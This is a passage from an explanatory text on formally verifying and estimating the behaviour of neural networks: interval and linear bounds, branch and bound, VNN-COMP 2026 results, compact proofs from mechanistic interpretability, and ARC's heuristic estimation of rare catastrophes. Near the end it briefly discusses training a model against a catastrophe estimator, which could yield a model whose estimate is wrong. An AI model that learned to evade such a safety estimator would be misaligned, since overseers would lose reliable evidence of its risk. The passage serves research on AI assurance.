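Intervals can become too wide when two values depend on the same input. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1]. This equals |x|, so the true range is [0, 1]. Interval propagation finds a range of [0, 1] for each ReLU and adds them to get [0, 2]. The upper bound is too high because the intervals don't record that only one ReLU can be above zero at a time.

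The error can multiply with each layer. Suppose a layer turns a pair of values (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2), and the network applies this layer twenty times, starting with a and b each in [−1, 1]. After one layer, each value lies between −√2 and √2, and the intervals are exact. In the second layer, the first value becomes

((a + b)/√2 + (a − b)/√2)/√2 = a.

The second value likewise becomes b, so every second layer undoes the one before it. After twenty layers, the network returns the original pair, still in [−1, 1]. Interval propagation instead multiplies the width by √2 in every layer. Since (√2)^20 = 1,024, it ends with a range of [−1,024, 1,024].

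The intervals again lose a connection between values. After the first layer, one value can be √2 only if the other is 0. On a graph, the possible pairs form a square standing on one corner, while the intervals describe the upright square around it, which has twice the area. The calculation for the second layer then starts from the larger square, and the same enlargement happens at each later layer. The bounds loosen even though this network has no ReLUs and just returns its input.

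### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation preserves many of these connections by storing two linear formulas for each neuron, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. In the twenty-layer example, the formula for the first value after every second layer is *a*, so the final range is exact.

ReLUs make this harder because their graph has a bend. Let h be the sum that enters a ReLU, and suppose the verifier has already worked out that h lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns h unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. The formulas stay exact in both cases. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is undecided, and the verifier bounds it with two straight lines. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give them in a form equivalent to

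αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the two upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to exactly 1. With α = 0 for both ReLUs, the lower lines add up to 0, so linear relaxation finds the true range of [0, 1]. A poor choice of α makes the bound worse. With α = 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, the lower bound is x, which can be as low as −1.

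The CROWN family of verifiers, named after a method published in 2018, passes lines like these through the whole network. A later member, α-CROWN, adjusts the values of α step by step to tighten the final bound.

Even with the best choice of α, the bounds can be too loose. The first two neurons in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's small example network compute z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). Suppose both inputs lie in [−1, 1] and we want to find the maximum of z1 + z2.

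| Method | Calculation | Upper bound on z1 + z2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 + 2 | 4 |
| Linear relaxation | (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 | 3 |
| True maximum | 2x1 when both ReLUs are active | 2 |

Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(z1 + z2 − 2.5). It always returns 0, but with an upper bound of 3 on z1 + z2, the verifier has to allow for an input as high as 0.5. The ReLU therefore counts as undecided and gets its own pair of approximate lines. Those lines are looser when the input range is wider. At h = 0 the ReLU returns 0, but the upper line is at 0.5 for a range of [−1, 1] and at 5 for a range of [−10, 10]. Loose bounds in one layer can thus leave more ReLUs undecided in the next and make the approximation of each one worse, which is the main reason bounds loosen as networks get deeper.

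### Splitting the undecided ReLUs

Branch and bound removes this error by considering cases. The verifier picks an undecided ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. It can represent that ReLU exactly in each case. It then recomputes the bounds and splits again wherever they are still too loose.

To prove that z1 + z2 never exceeds 2.5, for example, the steps are:

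1. Linear relaxation gives a bound of 3, which doesn't settle the question, so the verifier splits on z1.
2. If x1 + x2 is at most 0, then z1 is 0 and z2 is at most 2. This case needs no further work.
3. If x1 + x2 is at least 0, then z1 is x1 + x2, but the bound on the total is still 3, so the verifier splits this case on z2.
4. If z2 is active, the total is 2x1, which is at most 2. If z2 is 0, the total is x1 + x2, which is also at most 2.

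The proof takes three cases instead of the four possible combinations, because one case needed no second split. With k undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2^k cases. Checking all 2^100 cases for 100 undecided ReLUs would take about 40 trillion years at a billion cases a second. Good bounds and a good choice of which ReLU to split can avoid most of the cases, but because verification is NP-complete, probably no method can avoid this growth on every network.

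For a network with finitely many ReLUs, this method is complete if the verifier solves each final case exactly, meaning that it will eventually prove the property or find a counterexample. However, this may take far too long.

A verifier can also split the input ranges into smaller boxes, since narrower ranges leave fewer ReLUs undecided. This works well when there are few inputs. Halving each of five ranges gives 32 boxes, but halving the range of every colour value in a small photograph gives far too many to check.

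### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In the 2026 edition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, 13 verifiers competed on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

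The regular track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups, called benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. This percentage depends heavily on the choice of problems, since almost a third of them use small text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each. (A network's parameters are its weights and added constants.)

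The table shows the winner's results on five benchmarks. For VGG-16 and the lattice networks, the time limit is an average.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
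| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have become much faster on ACAS Xu since 2017, when Katz and colleagues needed days of computing for one property. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, each in less than two minutes.

The vision transformers classify colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. They use the same basic design as language models but have only two or three layers, and they classify 60% to 62% of test images correctly. The task in each problem is to determine whether the classification stays correct if every colour value can change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The benchmark excludes photographs for which an attack found a counterexample or simple linear relaxation was enough to settle the question,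 so the remaining problems are harder than average.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, taking about a second on each problem with a listed time. This result needs independent confirmation. The designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly declared every property proved could have got the same score. Ladner and colleagues include a warning that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. The organisers also counted ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. Its transformer proofs may still be correct, but the winner's 123 is a safer figure for how many of these problems tools can currently prove.

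VGG-16 is an image classifier with nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the larger transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems, which ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 colour values. The quickest proofs took about nine seconds and the three slowest about 18 minutes each. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. If few inputs change, or each changes very little, most ReLUs remain decided even in a large network.

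The traffic sign networks are much smaller than VGG-16, but no tool proved any property of them. These networks round many internal values to +1 or −1. If a neuron's input could fall on either side of zero, its output could be either +1 or −1, so narrowing the input range may not narrow the output range. This probably makes the properties harder to prove, though the 36 counterexamples also show that most of them are false.

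Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, makes networks harder to verify by replacing decided ReLUs with undecided ones. Each rewritten network gives the same output as the original for every input, so their behaviour tables are identical. Two tools still solved all 120 of the benchmark's problems, though the time limit for the rewritten networks was three times the usual one.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting, so comparing it with the winner gives some idea of how much branch and bound adds. SuperSimple settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, and the winner settled all of them. Across the regular track, SuperSimple produced 544 proofs and the winner produced 1,982. Part of the gap arises because SuperSimple had no graphics processor and some benchmarks had easy problems removed.

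*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller event, with seven tools and 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won that year too, and Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in both years used linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. VGG-16 was in the extended track in 2025, which was for benchmarks with less support from participants, and moved to the regular track in 2026. Because the selection of benchmarks changed, the overall scores are a poor measure of one year's progress.

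### The distance to a large language model

A current language model can have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. The transformer is the more informative comparison because its operations are closer to a language model's.

Several operations in a transformer are hard to bound. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops a method for carrying sets of inputs through transformers, with the aim of reaching models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The method computes weighted sums exactly but approximates softmax, layer normalisation (which rescales values according to their current average and spread) and activation functions. The vision transformer benchmark replaces layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which after training only multiplies and adds fixed constants.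 Even with this change, the winner left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved.

Text causes a further difficulty because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed gradually, and even a small rewording can reverse a sentence's meaning. The competition's safeNLP benchmark avoids this by verifying a small classifier whose inputs are numbers a language model has already produced from the text. Its designers start with a sentence, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human, and generate variants with spelling changes, word changes and paraphrases. A language model turns each variant into a list of numbers, which the designers reduce to 30. They draw the smallest box around these points, and the verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in it.

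Two tools solved all 1,080 of these problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A proof covers every variant that went into the box, but the language model may place a new paraphrase outside it. A counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces. The proofs don't cover the language model itself, which is by far the larger part of the system.

### Why most proofs concern one input

Most of the image properties in the competition are local, meaning they concern a small region around one known input, whereas a global property concerns the whole input space. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define a network as locally robust at an input x with correct class y if it assigns y to every input within a distance ε of x. To show why this matters, they use a photograph from a car's camera in which turning one pixel green makes a network mistake a red traffic light for a green one.

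A local proof can cover an enormous number of inputs that still make up only a tiny part of the input space. One proof for a vision transformer covers every picture made by letting each of the 3,072 colour values in a 32 by 32 photograph stay the same or move up or down one level. That is about 10^1,466 pictures. There are about 10^7,398 possible pictures of this size, so proofs for 100 photographs still leave out almost all of them.

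Researchers settle for analyzing a network around one input at a time partly for computational reasons. Narrow ranges around an input fix many ReLUs as either active or inactive. If the ranges cover every possible image, most ReLUs could be in either state, which makes the bounds very loose and can leave too many cases to check.

The other reason is that, as with Albarghouthi's cats, nobody can define the right answer for all possible images. This is easier near one photograph. A picture of a frog still shows a frog after barely visible changes, so one label is enough for the whole region. No useful classifier can guarantee that small changes never alter the class of any image. One can turn a picture of a frog into a picture of a truck by changing one colour value by one level at a time, and a classifier that gets both pictures right must change its answer at some step.

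Global properties are more practical when a network has few inputs and someone can state exactly what it must do. The lattice networks in the competition have two inputs, and the tools must check the whole square where both lie between −2 and 2. The winning tool settled all 32 problems, although some of these networks have tens of millions of parameters.

The cersyve benchmark is closer to a practical use. It covers control systems described by two to six numbers, and each network combines a controller, a model of how the system moves and a "safety certificate" that marks some states as safe. A verifier has to show, for every state within set limits, that if the state is marked safe, it meets the safety requirements and the system's next state is also marked safe. Together these conditions ensure that a system starting in a marked state never reaches an unsafe one, which the ten original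 ACAS Xu properties don't do. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six, but the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. Rounding and enumeration can also work for systems with so few inputs.

### The proved network and the running network

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may fail for the program that runs because of rounding errors, a problem that enumeration avoids. For example, suppose a neuron adds 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000. The exact total is 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding the first two numbers gives 100,000,000, because the format can't represent 100,000,001, so the total is 0. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Two programs that implement the same network on paper can therefore compute different totals for this neuron.

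Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and a proof with a comfortable margin usually holds despite rounding errors, though one with a tiny margin may not. The verifier also rounds its own calculations, but it can keep its bounds valid by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, is claimed to be sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

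This gap created a problem in the competition's scoring. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample even if it broke a property's limits by up to a small tolerance. Suppose a property allows inputs up to 1 and requires the output to stay below 5. An input of 1.00001 might push the output to 5, although no permitted input does. One tool could then prove the property while another produced an accepted counterexample, and both would count as correct.

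For 2026, the organisers stopped applying the tolerance to inputs. They run each claimed counterexample in their fixed software version and classify the result in one of three ways:

- If the input is within the stated limits and the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct.
- If the input is within the limits but the output only breaks the property when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points. The result can't count against another tool that claims a proof.
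- Otherwise the counterexample is incorrect.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample in the regular track. Agate had the most, 955, largely because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months.

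Problems with known answers can help catch such errors. The competition includes 100 networks built from logical formulas, much like the 3SAT construction, and half of them have a solution. Ladner and colleagues also want future verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. People would then need to trust only a simple checker, rather than the much more complicated program that found the proof.

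### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers can train a network so that simple bounds on it are much tighter than usual. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on examples, but not tight bounds. In certified training, developers compute bounds on the network's outputs for a small region around each training image, usually with intervals because these take little compute. They then adjust the weights to improve the worst case the bounds allow, in which the correct class gets its lowest possible score and the other classes get their highest.

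Training a network with interval bounds lowers its accuracy. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with a method that combines interval bounds with a search for harmful changes to the images. He then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer.

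| Images | Allowed change per colour value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
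| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and ordinary training can produce networks that classify more than 95% of them correctly. Training for guarantees against changes of up to 2/255 lowers accuracy to about 84%, and training for guarantees at 8/255 lowers it to about 57%. Changes of 8/255 are still hard to see, so this is a large loss of accuracy for a fairly modest guarantee.

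The two networks for changes of 2/255 also show how verification can limit what people know about a network. The wide one is more accurate but has a lower certified accuracy, 60.28% compared with 66.04% for the standard one. But the verifier gave no answer on 14.33% of the wide network's properties. If all of those hold, its true figure is 74.61%, while the standard network's can't be above 72.62%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but nobody can tell from these results. Ladner and colleagues include Kaulen's warning that better training is of limited use if the resulting guarantees take too much computing to establish.

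The user can run the verifier again on a new photograph. A proof then shows that small changes to the photograph wouldn't alter the network's answer, but not that the answer is correct, because a new photograph doesn't come with a label. The proof can therefore hold even if the network has classified a frog as a truck.

The loss of accuracy may be avoidable in principle. Neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, and Albarghouthi describes theoretical results that extend this by showing that some networks can do so and also have properties that interval propagation can verify. But the known way of constructing such a network is probably exponential in the size of the input domain.

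## Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

The verifiers in the competition don't use any explanation of why a network works, but researchers can sometimes find one by working out from the weights what algorithm the network carries out, which is called mechanistic interpretability. With a good description of the algorithm, they may be able to prove how well the network does on its whole input space without running it on every input.

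Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a task small enough to check every input, so they could compare each shorter proof with the exact answer. They trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Each transformer has one layer of attention and no ReLU neurons. On average, they give the right answer for 99.92% of inputs.

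Each proof gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy, meaning the share of all inputs it gets right. The proof consists of a calculation on the weights and a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks.

### How the networks find the largest number

Gross and colleagues studied one network closely and then confirmed their description with measurements on the rest. The networks work roughly as follows:

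1. Each of the four numbers gets an attention score, which is higher for larger numbers.
2. Softmax turns the four scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. Each number raises the output score for that same number, in proportion to its weight.
4. The number with the highest output score is the answer.

The attention score rises by 1.236 on average from one number to the next. Softmax weights are proportional to e^score, so 50 gets about e^1.236 ≈ 3.4 times the weight of 49. If the input is 10, 20, 60, 30, practically all the weight goes to 60. If the input is 60, 59, 59, 59, then at the average ratio 60 gets only 53% of the weight and the three 59s share 47%.

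The copying in step 3 is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 7^4 = 2,401 inputs consist entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers has a slight effect too, and the last number has a small direct effect on the output.

This description lets us skip most inputs. Suppose we want to know whether some wrong answer could outscore 60 on the input 10, 20, 60, 30. If we ignore the order, each number adds a separate amount to the comparison, positive if it favours the wrong answer and negative if it favours 60. (Softmax divides all these amounts by the same positive number, which doesn't change which answer wins.) Let a be the amount for 10, b the amount for 20, and R the total for 60 and 30. The network avoids this wrong answer if R + a + b is negative.

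Replacing the 20 with a second 10 would make the total R + 2a, and replacing the 10 with a second 20 would make it R + 2b. R + a + b is the average of these two totals, so it is negative if they both are. Therefore, if the network is right about both 10, 10, 60, 30 and 20, 20, 60, 30, it is also right about 10, 20, 60, 30.

It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. There are at most 64^3 = 262,144 ways to choose the largest number, the last number and one other, and the proof assumes the worst case for their order. Gross and colleagues call this a cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible values. For inputs of ten numbers, enumeration would cover 64^10 cases, or about 10^18. The cubic proof would still consider at most 262,144 choices and, by the formula for the computation required, would take only about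 six times as much work as for four numbers.

Another 100 strategies don't go through even these choices, so they have to use more of the description. For example, a number well below the largest gets very little weight, so the proof can assume the worst about what that number adds to the output scores without considering each possible number separately.

### Cheaper proofs and weaker bounds

The table shows the average bound over the 151 networks for some of the strategies. Operation counts are rounded to powers of two.

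| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force (enumeration) | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step described below | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, crude bound on the last number's direct effect | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

At a billion operations a second, brute force would take about 39 hours, the cubic proof 0.03 seconds and the best sub-cubic proof 0.002 seconds. The cubic proof is a very good trade-off, since it needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The last proof in the table is practically vacuous, because it guarantees a right answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

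The averaging step doubles the bound without noticeably changing the amount of computation. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to a score, where y is between 0 and 10, and another part contributes 10 − y, give or take 0.1 depending on a second number. The total is never below 9.9. A proof that minimizes each part separately gets 0 and −0.1, because it uses y = 0 for the first part and y = 10 for the second. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average of the second part, 10 − y, into the first. The first part is then always 10, the remainder is at least −0.1, and the bound is 9.9. This works because the second number hardly matters, which they knew from studying the network.

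They also found that a more accurate description gives a tighter bound. Some of their proofs assume that attention depends only on how large a number is. Among the 151 networks, the bounds were tighter where this assumption was closer to the truth, even though the proofs were equally long. A weak bound can therefore be a sign that the description is incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on how to judge interpretability research, treats the method mainly as a way to test explanations and recommends it for measuring both their accuracy and their simplicity.

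### Errors with no known structure

Any simple description of a network leaves something out. In these transformers, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is very close to a simple pattern in which only the size of each number matters. To save computation, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but they couldn't show how the errors would combine without much more computation. They had to assume the worst combination, which made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the accuracy bound vacuous.

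They call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. Suppose a network's answer is safe as long as the total error in some score stays below 0.5, and 100 parts of the network each contribute an error of 0.01, either positive or negative. If the signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.1, because random errors mostly cancel and their sum grows with the square root of their number. But if all the errors have the same sign, the total is 1, and a proof has to allow for that unless somebody can show that it never happens. With 10,000 such errors, the typical total would be about 1 and the worst would be 100.

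Interval bounds grow too wide for a similar reason, and sometimes a better description would help. But Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel. The errors may cancel simply because they are unrelated, and proving that can take as much computation as calculating the errors.

### From toy tasks to language models

Other researchers have applied the method to networks that do different kinds of arithmetic. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 7 = 4 on a 12-hour dial. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), earlier researchers had explained most of a network for this task but not its middle layer of ReLU neurons. One team had described that layer by running it on every input, which only lists its output for each one and isn't feasible for larger inputs. The paper instead explains the layer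 as doing numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve with a sum.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks trained on a broader class of operations that includes modular addition. It reports that two earlier teams that had claimed to understand such networks missed much of their internal structure. The paper's own description led to useful bounds for a large fraction of the networks tested. Many of the other networks did not fit the description at all, so trying to write a proof showed where the explanation was wrong.

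For all these proofs, people had to work out a new description for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to represent the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. The proof follows these features through the model one layer at a time. The error after each layer is at most K times the error before it, plus any error added by approximating that layer, where K is the most the layer can magnify an existing error. Errors can therefore multiply from layer to layer, as they do with intervals.

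The paper's main tests used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes coherent English stories. The bounds are useful for single layers but vacuous for the whole model. One cause is that several features usually affect a neuron at once, while the proof handles them one at a time. The strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on an average neuron. The researchers raised this to 80% by changing how they trained the crosscoder, but the error in reconstructing the model's activity grew by 20%. The change should tighten the bounds, but not enough to make them useful for the whole model.

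*BlockCert* (2025) compares a larger model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, with a version extracted from it block by block. It adds up the blocks' errors, each multiplied by how much later blocks might magnify it. The software Lean checks the proof of this general formula. However, the numbers used for TinyLlama come partly from measurements on a sample of inputs, and the paper assumes a limit on magnification that nobody can yet prove for all inputs. It explicitly does not claim a guarantee for every input of a real language model.

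### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way around structureless errors might be to estimate what typically happens instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has worked on this idea for several years. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes using "heuristic arguments", which treat two events as independent and multiply their probabilities when nothing is known about how the events are related. Anyone who later finds a connection can revise the estimate.

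The gate from the beginning can serve as an example. With a weight of −1 on the hold switch, it opens if both buttons are pressed, or if at least one button is pressed and the hold switch is off. If all eight inputs are equally likely, we can estimate how often it opens as follows:

1. The probability that both buttons are pressed is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
2. The probability that at least one is pressed is 3/4, so the probability that this happens with the hold switch off is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.
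3. If the conditions in steps 1 and 2 were independent, both would fail with probability 3/4 × 5/8 = 15/32, so the gate would open with probability 17/32, or about 0.53.

The true figure is 4/8, or 0.5. The estimate is too high because the two conditions are related. Whenever both buttons are pressed, at least one is. If we notice this, we can work out that both conditions hold with probability 1/8 rather than 1/4 × 3/8. The corrected estimate is 1/4 + 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/2, which is exact.

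The error can be much larger. Christiano and colleagues describe a small circuit that outputs 1 if exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Each value has an estimated 3/8 probability of being 1, so the presumption of independence gives a probability of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64 that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 2/8, because the two values depend on a shared input and usually agree.

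The 37% chance mentioned earlier, that no input to SHA-256 produces a given randomly chosen hash, is also a heuristic estimate, because it treats the hashes of different inputs as independent. Christiano and colleagues say that substantially changing an estimate of this kind would be a major discovery in cryptanalysis.

Heuristic estimates are especially attractive for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the chance of all three is 10^−18. Observing the catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results would take only about three million.

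For a real network, the Center doesn't expect the relevant structure to be simple enough for a person to understand. An algorithm would use an explanation that might be as long and as hard to understand as the network. Ideally, another algorithm would have built up this explanation during training. The Center conjectures that, with the right explanation, such an estimate can always be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing. It calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

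### Tests against sampling

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested the idea by trying to estimate the average output of untrained networks with random weights. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain stack of layers like the ones described at the beginning.) The inputs were random real numbers from a bell curve, so the input space was infinite.

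The method, cumulant propagation, starts with a statistical summary of the inputs and updates it layer by layer. The simplest version tracks little more than the average value of each neuron. More detailed versions also track how pairs of neurons vary together, then groups of three or four. The method applies the presumption of independence by ignoring relationships more complicated than those it tracks.

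On networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling. With four hidden layers, they did about 10 to 100 times better. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The comparison counts arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

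The results were also good for rare events with a probability of about one in 570,000, where the typical error was below 30% of the true probability. Sampling with similar computing resources would allow only 5,695 runs, which would usually contain no such event.

We can learn little about trained networks from these tests. When a network's weights are random, complicated relationships between its neurons are weak, so ignoring them does little harm, but training can make some of these relationships strong. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows that this is a problem even in tiny networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

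| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

For the 10-parameter network, the researchers estimated an error rate of about one in 13,000 with a handful of calculations. Estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of samples. For the 432-parameter network, they could explain what several of the neurons compute but couldn't turn this into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. The Center says doing as well as sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

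*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) also tested related methods on small language models. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular unlikely token first. Methods that search for inputs leading to that token did best, followed by methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity, and both did better than plain sampling.

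*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. The search methods often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and so returned an estimate of zero. The main extrapolation method splits each record of the model's activity into two parts and recombines parts from different records, as if they were independent. This turns n records into n^2, but the method only ensures that the parts are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x^2 are uncorrelated, although x determines x^2. In the experiments, this method mostly overestimated the probabilities of the rarest events.

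If the event is a catastrophe, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate. Parulekar and Liu found that their own method, which doesn't rely on this independence assumption, often had smaller errors, but the older method could still do better when they penalised underestimates heavily.

### Wrong without warning

The main objection to heuristic estimates is that they can be badly wrong without any sign of it. If a proof method can't handle a network, it gives a vacuous bound or no answer, so the user can see that it has failed, whereas a heuristic method always gives a number. Suppose the three conditions in the catastrophe example always occur together. The true probability is then one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, but measuring each condition separately would give the same results.

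An estimate made with high confidence can also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues show that presuming independence gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring whole numbers are both prime. In fact, 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbours is even. The probability of 1 accounts for chance but not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection. Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that valid arguments can make an estimate worse, and that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them.

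They reply that a proof has to rule out every possible connection, which is often far harder than accounting for the known ones. Their approach works well for many questions about prime numbers. But it depends on human judgement about which connections to look for, and in 2022 they knew of no formal method that had all the properties they wanted. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) is a later attempt to specify what a good method should do.

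The objection matters more if developers use the estimates in training, as the Center hopes they will. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This training could make catastrophes rarer, but it could also produce a model whose estimate is wrong. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it, and nobody has built one yet. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director calls the research programme "an ambitious bet".

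The accuracy of the estimates is also hard to check where people would need them most. Wu and colleagues measured the errors in their estimates by running about 17 billion samples through each small network and comparing the results. For a large model and an event too rare to show up in any practical number of runs, researchers would have nothing to compare the estimate with.

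## Bounds on how often a model fails

People often accept a system that fails occasionally, as long as they know how often. "At most one input in a thousand goes wrong" is a weaker claim than "no input goes wrong", and ordinary testing can support it without a proof or an explanation of how the network works. The test inputs must be a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use.

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance that n tests all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, 300 tests would all succeed with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Someone who has seen 300 successes and no failures can therefore conclude that p is below 1%, unless something happened that had less than a 5% chance. In general, (1 − p)^n falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm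 of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. (This means that the method gives a false bound at most 5% of the time.)

The size of the input space doesn't appear in the formula. Three thousand tests without a failure give a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate of the small image classifier, which has 10^1,888 possible inputs, and they would give the same bound for a network with infinitely many. Sampling therefore avoids the combinatorial explosion, but a finite input space doesn't make the bound tighter.

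A bound on how often a model fails gives little information about inputs that someone picks on purpose. KataGo plays far better than any human, but it lost nearly every game to an opponent trained to beat it. A low failure rate can also still mean many failures. A system that fails on 0.1% of requests will fail about 1,000 times in a million requests.

### One failure in a billion

Flight-critical parts of a commercial aircraft must commonly have a failure probability of at most 10^−9 on a ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion ten-hour tests without a failure. That is 3.4 million years of testing, or 3,400 years with a thousand copies running continuously. If one test fails, the number of tests required rises to about 4.7 billion.

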